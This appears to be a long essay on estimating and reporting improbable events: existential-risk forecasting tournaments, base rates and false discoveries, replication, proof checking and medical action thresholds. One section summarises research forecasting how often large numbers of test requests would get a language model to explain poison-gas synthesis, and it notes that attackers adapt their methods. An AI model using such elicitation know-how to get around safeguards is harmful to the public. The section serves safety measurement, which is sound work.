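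Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They note that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

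The format may partly explain the disagreement. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) recalled slow replies, hasty notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. But in a follow-up project, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI risk, and Karger says they understood each other's arguments well by the end. They still barely converged, with the worried group putting the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The two groups gave similar probabilities (40% and 30%) to a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next 1,000 years, so much of their disagreement was apparently about when things might go wrong.

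### Why short-range accuracy has not settled it

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate on these questions. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero.

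The questions were often a poor test of the long-run disagreement. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) points out that both camps had given similar answers to many of them. If people who fear extinction and people who do not both give an event a 30% probability, its occurrence favors neither view (a likelihood ratio of 1). The follow-up project searched for questions that would divide the two sides, but even the best one was expected to close only about 1 point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

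The questions on AI progress did separate the groups. Experts gave the actual results on four AI tests an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. This is evidence that the superforecasters expected AI to develop too slowly, but much weaker evidence about the danger. Among the superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. In the survey, they put it at 1% if machines that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. For experts, the figures were 2% and 6%. So most of the disagreement would remain even if both groups were certain that such machines would arrive by then.

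A short record also favours people who give low probabilities. Individual participants failed to beat a simple forecast of no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. For dates after 2030, the organizers could not wait for outcomes, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates, and Hadshar says this would justify giving their forecasts more weight if the skill also predicts accuracy. But superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have already known each other's views.

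The tournament's organizers, Karger and colleagues, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters can achieve only so much with "rare or unprecedented events". In the interview, Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that most research on forecasting concerns events with a true probability between 20% and 80%. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had called such contests "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is too slow. In a separate survey, the public's answers changed greatly with the format of the question.

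The experts' median may also be unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks especially seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. Morris also proposed testing people in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known, and Karger has since helped do this with language models in the replayed city and strategy games.

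### Extrapolating a model's rare outputs

Some rare events with no record are much easier to study. Before releasing a language model, a developer may want to know whether any of the next 100,000 requests will get the model to explain how to make a poison gas. If 1,000 test requests all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% per request, which still allows 300 successes in 100,000 requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn much more from the same 1,000 tests by measuring how close each request came to succeeding.

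They call the chance that a request produces the bad output its elicitation probability. Because a model gives a probability to each successive token, multiplying these yields the probability of a specific harmful sentence, even if it is far too small to appear in any sample. Jones and colleagues rank the test requests by this number. The top 1% shows roughly what to expect from the worst of 100 requests, and the top 0.1% what to expect from the worst of 1,000. Write $Q(n)$ for the probability that only 1 request in $n$ exceeds. They found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

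$$-\log Q(n) = k\,n^{-d}$$

where $k$ and $d$ are positive constants. On suitable scales this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest-ranked test requests and extend to larger $n$.

Suppose that $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. Making $n$ ten times larger multiplied the exponent by two thirds, so the next values are about $10^{-2.67}$ for 10,000 requests and $10^{-1.78}$ for 100,000. The developer has never seen a request with a success rate above about 1 in 10,000, but should expect the worst of 100,000 requests to succeed about 1.7% of the time.

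The straight line has some support in theory. Statisticians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a line. To test it, they wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared them with the rest. With 900 test requests and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings, the share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse and guessed too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

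The total risk also depends on the many requests that are individually unlikely to succeed. If request $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one bad output is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With 100,000 requests at 1 in 100,000 each, this is 63%.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same population as the test requests, and that the ten highest already belong to the tail that matters. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 knows a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including the trick, so the fitted line will almost certainly not reflect it, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100,000 users will try it. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that scores can also miss a small mixture like this. People who attack models also change their methods when the old ones fail. Jones and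 colleagues did not test such shifts, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while real deployments are far larger.

Ordinary sampling would need about a million answers to measure a probability near 1 in 100,000. Two papers estimate the probability of a rare output for one fixed prompt more efficiently. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, steer a tiny story-writing model towards unusual text, then weight each result by how much less often the unsteered model would have produced it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and pause its answers partway. They copy the unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event and discard some of the others. If an answer that stands for 1% of the probability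 becomes ten copies, each copy stands for 0.1%, so the total stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however one groups the answers, although bad grouping makes individual estimates less reliable.

Dorman and colleagues suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation across prompts. Both steps would still need a grader, usually another model, to recognize the bad output. If the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, and the real behaviour occurs once in a million answers, about 99% of the flagged answers will be false alarms. The chance of a measurement error is then much larger than the probability being measured, just as the chance of a flaw in a safety argument can be much larger than the risk it estimates.

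### A number, a range or a bound

A language model can defensibly give a single number when a record supports it. For example, both groups in the tournament put the chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at about 1 in 25,000, and a model can cite that figure with its source. A model can also give a number for rare outputs, with an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten in either direction, if it states which population of requests the number covers and how far the estimate extrapolates.

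For the collider, an upper bound is more honest than a single estimate. A model that repeats $10^{-40}$ as the probability of disaster treats the argument behind that figure as if it could not be wrong. It could instead report that the published arguments imply practically no risk, and that the probability is below one in a million even allowing for a mistake in them. This bound assumes that the prior probability of disaster and the chance of a flaw are each no more than about 1 in 1,000. Both assumptions are judgements, so the model should state them. It should not give a lower limit, because the evidence doesn't support one.

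We have no calculation that bounds the risk of extinction from AI and no track record to estimate it from, so a model should report a range of orders of magnitude and say who gave the figures and when. A single average would hide the choice of averaging method. For 2030, the two medians are 0.0001% and 0.02%. Their ordinary average is about 0.01%, but their geometric average, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.0014%. If someone gives each figure an even chance of being right, their own probability is the ordinary average, which comes almost entirely from the higher figure. A model that reports the range therefore also needs to say how much weight it gives to the top.

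## Claims of new findings

People claim discoveries every day, and later work confirms or refutes many of them, so we can count how often they hold up, which we can't do for forecasts of extinction. Even careful researchers can make improbable claims. Most ideas that researchers test are wrong, so a small error rate can produce more false discoveries than true ones.

Suppose a laboratory screens 100,000 chemicals for an effect that 1 in 1,000 of them has. The screen detects 80% of the 100 chemicals that work and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 that don't, which gives 80 true claims and 999 false ones. It is fair to call the screen a reliable source, since it classified 99% of the chemicals correctly. But if someone hears only about the flagged chemicals, about 93% of the claims they hear will be false.

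### The share of positive claims that are true

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for the detection rate and $\alpha$ for the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{share of positive claims that are true} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Doctors had long used this formula for medical tests. Ioannidis applied it to science as a whole in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). Pauker pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (2005) that the formula is simpler in terms of odds, where a positive study has a likelihood ratio of $s/\alpha$. For the screen, this ratio is 80, which turns odds of 1:999 into 80:999.

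As with tests for rare diseases, false positives matter most. Detecting every chemical that works would raise the share of true claims from 7% to only 9%, but cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 44%.

Ioannidis added a term for bias, $u$, the share of analyses that should have found nothing but end up as positive claims anyway, for instance because researchers tried several methods and reported the one that worked. If $R$ is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, then even a test that makes no errors of its own leaves the share of true claims at

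$$\frac{R}{R+u}$$

If 1 in 1,000 tested hypotheses is true, and bias causes 1% of the studies that should have found nothing to report a finding, then a reported finding has at most about a 9% chance of being true, however strict the statistical test. Ioannidis concluded that for most study designs and settings a research claim is more likely to be false than true, particularly where studies are small, effects are weak and many teams are pursuing the same result.

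Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that the argument relies on published studies, most of which would be false if it were right, and that nobody can know the prior probabilities it needs. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular, saying that its model makes all studies weak evidence from the start. The usual threshold in science is a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 5% of the time if there were no effect. If a model treats all results below that threshold alike, a single study can never multiply the odds that a hypothesis is true by more than 20, although a p-value of 0.00001 is usually much stronger evidence than one of 0.04.

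Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. This reply answers the objection for weak results but not for strong ones. No one disputed the formula, but the word "most" in his title depends on base rates he had to assume.

More recently, Vu and Faridani estimated such priors in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), inferring the spread of true effects in experimental economics from published results. By their estimate, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has only a 25% chance of being significant again in a repeat of the same size. A small study will often miss a real effect, so this does not mean that 75% of such results are false. They put the probability that the true effect is close to zero at just 16%. They also cite a 2025 estimate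 by Lang that 65% of narrowly significant findings in economics are probably false. The two estimates cover different sets of studies and define "false" differently, but the gap between them suggests that Wren's worry about unknown priors still applies.

### Searching many candidates

In Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems*, language models scan each day's news reports for an unusual event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. The models miss a real event 1% of the time, and when there is no event, they invent one 1% of the time. On a given day, the chance of a correct alarm is 0.099% and the chance of a false one is 0.999%, so about ten in eleven alarms are false. Someone watching for 1,000 such events would get about one real alarm and ten false ones a day, and would have to check them all.

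Kucharski took the 1% from a test of how often models make things up when they summarise short documents. A model used to detect a particular event could do better or much worse, so anyone building such a system should measure its false-positive rate on days when the event did not occur.

AI agents that analyse data can test far more hypotheses than a person can. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that they may produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them, and proposes using the agents mainly to try to refute hypotheses. An agent that tests 100,000 hypotheses will find about ten results with a p-value below 1 in 10,000 even if every hypothesis is false. If it reports only the best one, that result will look like very strong evidence to the reader.

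The number of candidates does not change the probability that any one claim is true if the base rate and error rates stay the same. If the laboratory had screened 1,000 chemicals instead of 100,000, a flagged one would still have a 7% chance of working. But a very broad search usually includes many poor candidates, which lowers the base rate, and it gives researchers more opportunity to report selectively.

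### When a second check helps

A second test multiplies the odds again, by

$$\frac{P(\text{second test flags it} \mid \text{real, first test flagged it})}{P(\text{second test flags it} \mid \text{not real, first test flagged it})}$$

In Kucharski's example, a second model with an independent 1% error rate would raise the probability that a flagged event is real from 9% to 91%. If the second model repeated half of the first model's false alarms, the probability would rise only to 16%, and if it repeated all of them, the probability would not rise at all.

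Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, which are the models people would choose as checkers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI grader. Voting did not solve the problem in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

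A checker can also be useless because it approves almost everything, even if it shares no errors. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models rated nearly all of the hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. If a hypothesis would get the same rating whether or not it was true, that rating has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

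The best second check is one that would fail for different reasons than the first. A person can check a news alarm by opening the original report, and another team can check a scientific finding by collecting new data. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argue that even a little replication greatly raises the share of claims that are true. They cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only 6 replicated consistently. Some of the other 160 may still be real, because if each study has a 50% chance of detecting a real link, three studies will all detect it only 1 time in 8.

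A failed replication is much weaker evidence than a successful one. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani calculate that a successful replication lowers the probability of a near-zero effect from 16% to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%. The odds change by a factor of about 9 after a success and about 1.4 after a failure.

AI can reduce the work some checks take. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse data from 180 published studies. They recommend this for screening but not as a substitute for expert judgement. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report that scientists working with AI auditors found 14 times as many real errors in an AI system's research as scientists who reviewed it by hand. Reanalysis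 can catch a mistake in the calculations, but if an instrument gave wrong readings, every analysis of them will be wrong too.

### The neutrinos that arrived early

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a team of physicists in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres through the ground from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Based on its estimate of its errors, the team calculated that chance would produce such a gap about once in a billion times. But a century of evidence supported the rule that nothing travels faster than light. Neutrinos from a star seen exploding in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light, and at OPERA's speed they would have arrived about four years early.

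The physicists had spent months looking for a mistake without finding one. In their paper, they reported the measurement and its error margins in full, said they would keep looking for unknown faults, and wrote, "We deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation of the results." Some newspapers reported that Einstein had been wrong, but the physicists had said only that they were confident their instruments showed an early arrival. They had not claimed that anything had travelled faster than light.

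The one-in-a-billion figure ruled out only random error. Suppose, for illustration, that faster-than-light neutrinos had a prior probability of 1 in a million and an unnoticed timing fault of this size had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Both would explain the early arrival equally well, so the measurement doesn't change the odds between them, which remain 1,000:1 in favour of a fault. A longer run of the same experiment would have made random error even less plausible without changing those odds.

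That autumn the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos. This ruled out an error in how they had matched arrivals to departures, and the 20 neutrinos they detected were again about 60 nanoseconds early. In February 2012 they announced they had found a loose fibre-optic cable in the timing system. The second run had used the same cable. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, then measured neutrinos arriving at the speed of light, within its margin of error.

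### What a proof checker establishes

Computer programs can check every step of a mathematical proof, a kind of check that physics lacks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs in this way, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

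OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). This number matters for the proofs without code. If the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems it could not solve, about 37 of the 372 results would be false, or a tenth. The number of attempts makes almost no difference for a proof checked in Lean, because Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) noted on his blog that it had not said how many other problems it had tried. That number would help predict how the model will do on the next problem, but its absence is no reason to doubt a checked proof.

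A successful check shows that the statement in the code follows from the definitions in the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, explains what people still have to check, including whether that statement is the theorem in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. The two-line version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

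Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

An expert can usually compare the statements quickly, but it can take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This is sensible, since a mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and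 so impossible to prove, although it could also make the theorem too easy to prove.

Somebody also has to run the code, which for a long proof may need a very powerful computer. The checker could also have a bug, and Lean has had one that could have let a false proof through. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that only the program's small core has to be trustworthy, and that other programs can check the same proof independently. These safeguards make a shared error much less likely than it is between two language models.

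Lean does not check whether a result is new or whether its authors gave proper credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that mathematicians complained about OpenAI's academic conduct that August. Such a complaint can be justified even if every proof is correct.

### Can models predict which findings are true?

Most findings have no proof to check, so it would be useful if a model could estimate their probability directly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) gave models the results of up to 16 related experiments and asked for the probability of a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time. But their Brier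 scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

The models' probabilities were too low for this test, in which half of the hypotheses were true. Igoe and colleagues had balanced the set because the original data were uneven. A model that expected most hypotheses to be false, as they are in many real searches, would therefore have looked badly calibrated. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so a mismatch in expected base rates is probably not the whole explanation.

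Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Ibis0, with proper scoring rules, and it was much better calibrated on the same balanced mix. Like the RareLens risk estimates, its probabilities would need correcting for a different base rate. In a search where 1 hypothesis in 1,000 is true, a probability of 90% would become about 0.9%.

All the models changed their estimates too much in response to new evidence. When the untrained version of Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its changes in log-odds were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. This error is especially dangerous for improbable hypotheses, since an experiment that should double the odds would instead multiply them by 256.

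*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could predict if particular advances would happen by a given date. The best model was right 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. That comparison may be unfair, because the models were also scored on reversed versions of the questions, and a constant answer should get about 50% across both versions. The models still did no better than chance.

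One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without increasing its side effects. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered no, reasoning that the base rate for such a specific finding was low. That reasoning is sound for an arbitrary finding, but it failed here because Wu and colleagues had built the questions from published advances and altered versions of them, which made 43% of the answers "yes".

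In Sehwag, Lau and colleagues' *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They were right 14–26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The experts could tell which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

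Forecasts of replication are more promising, but they don't necessarily need a language model. Vu and Faridani's formula uses little more than a finding's p-value and the typical results in its field, and it predicted replications better than markets where researchers bet on them. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside algorithms trained on 402 past replications. These mixed markets generally did at least as well as the algorithms alone. The test covered only 30 findings, five from each of six fields, so the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points.

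In the large replication projects, 36% of findings in psychology and 61% in experimental economics replicated. If a model predicts well which of these findings replicate, that shows it can distinguish 30% from 70%, but it is little evidence that it can distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) reports that later research matched 2.5% of GPT-6's hypotheses and 2.3% of Claude Opus 5's. This looks more like a base rate for AI-generated ideas, but a match means only that scientists later worked on something similar. Some of the matched hypotheses may be false, and some of the others may be true but untested.

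### What a report of a finding should contain

A model that reports a finding should first state how often claims of that kind have been true, and specify the group of claims that rate describes. For a chemical from the laboratory's screen, the rate is 1 in 1,000. If nobody has measured the rate, a rough range is better than omitting the prior, because readers who see only the evidence are likely to start from roughly even odds.

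Next, the report should state the strength of the evidence, ideally as a likelihood ratio, and the alternative it was measured against. "The flag makes it 80 times more likely that the chemical works" would be wrong, because the flag multiplies the odds by 80 and raises the probability from 0.1% to 7%. If the evidence only rules out chance, as OPERA's did, the report should name the other remaining explanations.

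The report should also give the number of candidates searched and the number flagged, here 100,000 and 1,079. A model that did the search itself should include the analyses it tried and dropped, because readers can't reconstruct them. Leaving them out would hide the bias that Ioannidis represented by $u$.

The report should state what kind of error each check could have caught. "A second model agreed" adds little if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, while "another laboratory repeated the test with a fresh sample" rules out contamination of the first sample. For a formal proof, the report should state whether someone has run the code and compared the theorem stated in it with the one in the paper. If nobody has checked a flagged chemical, the model can give the chemical about a 7% chance of working and add that a positive result from an independent repeat of the screen would raise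 this to about 86%.

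## When an improbable hypothesis should be reported

A 7% chance that a chemical works justifies repeating a cheap screen, but not building a factory. Whether a probability is high enough to act on depends on the loss from acting if the hypothesis is false and the gain if it is true.

### The action threshold

In 1975, Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a method for calculating how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it from four utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. Let $U_1$ be the utility of treating an ill patient, $U_2$ of treating a healthy one, $U_3$ of leaving an ill patient untreated and $U_4$ of leaving a healthy one untreated. The benefit of treating rightly is $B = U_1 - U_3$, and the harm of treating needlessly is $H = U_4 - U_2$. If the disease has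 probability $p$, treatment is better on average when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If $B$ equals $H$, the threshold is 50%. If $B$ is 500 times $H$, the threshold is 1 in 501, so a doctor should treat even though 500 of every 501 such treatments may be unnecessary.

For the man with chest pain, recognising a type A dissection raises two-month survival from 50% to 80%. If every dissection were type A, finding one would save 0.3 lives on average. With a 1 in 980 chance that he has a dissection, a scan would be worthwhile if a needless one does less harm than a 1 in 3,300 chance of death. That harm includes radiation, follow-up tests for harmless findings, and delays for other patients who need the scanner.

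$B$ is the part of the loss that acting can prevent, so a fatal disease with no treatment can have a small $B$. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice. If a model estimates the probability of a *fatal* dissection, for instance, that probability already includes the chance of dying, so $B$ should not include it again.

The same paper reports that doctors seldom use the method because its thresholds have usually looked implausibly different from the ones they use in practice. Double counting and patients' values may each explain some of this difference. If a patient minds a needless treatment twice as much as the standard calculation assumes, their threshold is about twice as high.

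### Considering, mentioning, checking and acting

A model can consider a hypothesis while it reasons, mention it to the reader, recommend a check, or act on it. These steps have different downsides, so each has its own probability threshold. Considering an aortic dissection takes little computing time, so the threshold is close to zero. Opening a healthy man's chest could kill him, so surgery requires near certainty.

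A check is justified at a much lower probability than treatment is. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives two thresholds. A doctor should do nothing below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. Suppose that the benefit of a treatment is 10 times its harm, and that a harmless test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Without the test, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above about 9%. With it, the doctor should test anyone whose probability is between about 0.6% and 49%. The test lowers the minimum probability worth pursuing by a factor of about 16, because 95% of healthy patients test negative and avoid the treatment.

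Mentioning is harder to analyse, because a mention helps only if it changes what the reader does. Suppose it leads a share $r_1$ of ill readers and a share $r_0$ of healthy ones to get a check they would otherwise have skipped, and causes each healthy reader an amount of worry $h$. If $B$ and $H$ now refer to the check, the mention does more good than harm when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{r_0H + h}{r_1B}$$

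Let $B$ be 500 times $H$, and let the harm from worry be a hundredth of $H$. If a bare mention of dissection leads 30% of ill and healthy readers alike to go to hospital, the threshold is about 1 in 485, slightly higher than the 1 in 501 for recommending the check outright. A mention can therefore need more justification than a recommendation. But suppose the model adds that the pain of a dissection usually starts abruptly, and may tear or spread to the back. Readers can compare this description with their own pain, which the model may not know about. If 80% of ill readers and 5% of healthy ones then go, the threshold falls to about 1 in 6,700. On these figures, a probability of 1 in 980 would justify the fuller mention but not the bare one.

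One check can also cover several hypotheses. An emergency doctor who examines the man will look for a heart attack as well as a dissection, so the model should decide whether to send him there based on the total probability of the conditions the visit could catch. If a heart attack alone has a 3% chance, that total is well above 1 in 501, and the model should tell him to seek emergency care, whatever it tells him about dissection.

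### Diagnoses not to miss

Ordering possible causes by probability puts the dangerous ones at the bottom. Ordering them by expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the loss that a missed diagnosis would cause and treatment could prevent, can reverse the list. The figures here are only illustrative:

| Cause of chest pain | Probability | Preventable loss if missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
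| Strained muscle | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Heartburn | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Heart attack | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| Aortic dissection | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 |

Aortic dissection is 400 times less probable than a strained muscle, but has a larger expected loss. This is why doctors learn lists of diagnoses not to miss. For chest pain, the usual list includes heart attack, dissection, a clot in the lungs, a collapsed lung under pressure and a torn oesophagus. Each can kill within hours, and each is treatable.

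A list like this mostly lowers the threshold for considering a disease. A doctor can then dismiss many of the entries after a few questions, an examination or a cheap blood test, without scanning everybody. A chatbot can use the list the same way, by asking whether the pain came on suddenly before deciding whether to mention dissection. If it shows readers a list ordered by expected loss, it should explain the order, or they may assume the second disease is the second most likely.

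### The case for mentioning, premise by premise

The general argument for reporting an improbable but serious hypothesis has four premises:

1. Silence has a large expected loss.
2. A mention costs little.
3. The model knows the probability to within a factor of about ten.
4. The reader will respond in proportion to it.

Leaving out an improbable hypothesis may do little harm, even when the stakes are high, if mentioning it would not change what the reader does. If leaving out aortic dissection meant that every case went unrecognised, about one in 3,300 people with chest pain would die as a result. Fewer would actually die, because many would go to hospital anyway. Most readers can do almost nothing about a catastrophe that could kill billions, so little is lost by leaving it out of an answer to a curious student, but leaving it out of a briefing for the agency that funds the experiment could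 do great harm.

Mentioning an improbable hypothesis once usually does little harm, but each added mention leaves readers with less attention for the others. In a 2006 review of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those alerts were wrong or irrelevant, so overriding them was often sensible, but the habit can extend to alerts that matter. Because of this alert fatigue, a more sensitive warning system can catch fewer cases. Suppose 100 patients have an arterial dissection. If a strict system warns 50 of them and 80% heed the warning, 40 get to hospital. If a looser system warns 90 but only 30% still heed its warnings, 27 do. A warning that appears in every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reader learns nothing from it.

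Mentioning an improbable diagnosis also leads to tests. In Thokala and colleagues' data, doctors ordered about 34 scans for each case of acute aortic syndrome. Scanning everybody with chest pain would take about 980 scans for each dissection. Neither rate is unreasonable when a missed case may be fatal, but if a model's mentions push doctors towards the higher rate, the extra scans need a justification.

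A rough probability is often enough. Suppose the best guess is 1 in 980, but the truth is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of those two possibilities is about 1 in 194, so the uncertainty raises the probability to use in the decision. Bias is a bigger problem. Every model tested on the simulated city overestimated rare events, and a model that never gives a probability below 5% will put every hypothesis above a threshold of 1 in 501.

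*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how readers respond to a model's advice. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physicians were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 if one did.

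These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged the citations, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the more plausible ones. The questions were also not about rare dangers. Still, the result is especially concerning for improbable hypotheses, because a model can easily find a real case report of almost any rare disease. The citation shows that the disease exists, but a reader may take it as evidence that the patient has it. This last premise seems the weakest of the four.

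### How many false alarms are worth it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, and Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, have argued over how much probability estimates help with such dangers. In 2022, Taleb and colleagues called the superforecasting research a "masquerade". According to *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, Taleb's group objects that skill on short-range questions is no guide to extreme events, and would rather accept many false alarms than miss a danger to a whole system.

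Tetlock and colleagues reply that finding better forecasters and choosing when to sound an alarm are separate tasks. They estimate that superforecasters who catch 50% of real threats also raise an alarm for about 16% of harmless ones. The false-alarm rate rises to about 50% if they catch 84% of real threats, and to about 90% if they catch 99%. For ordinary forecasters, the false-alarm rates at the same three levels are about 31%, 67% and 96%. Better forecasting reduces the false alarms for a given number of hits, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more threats.

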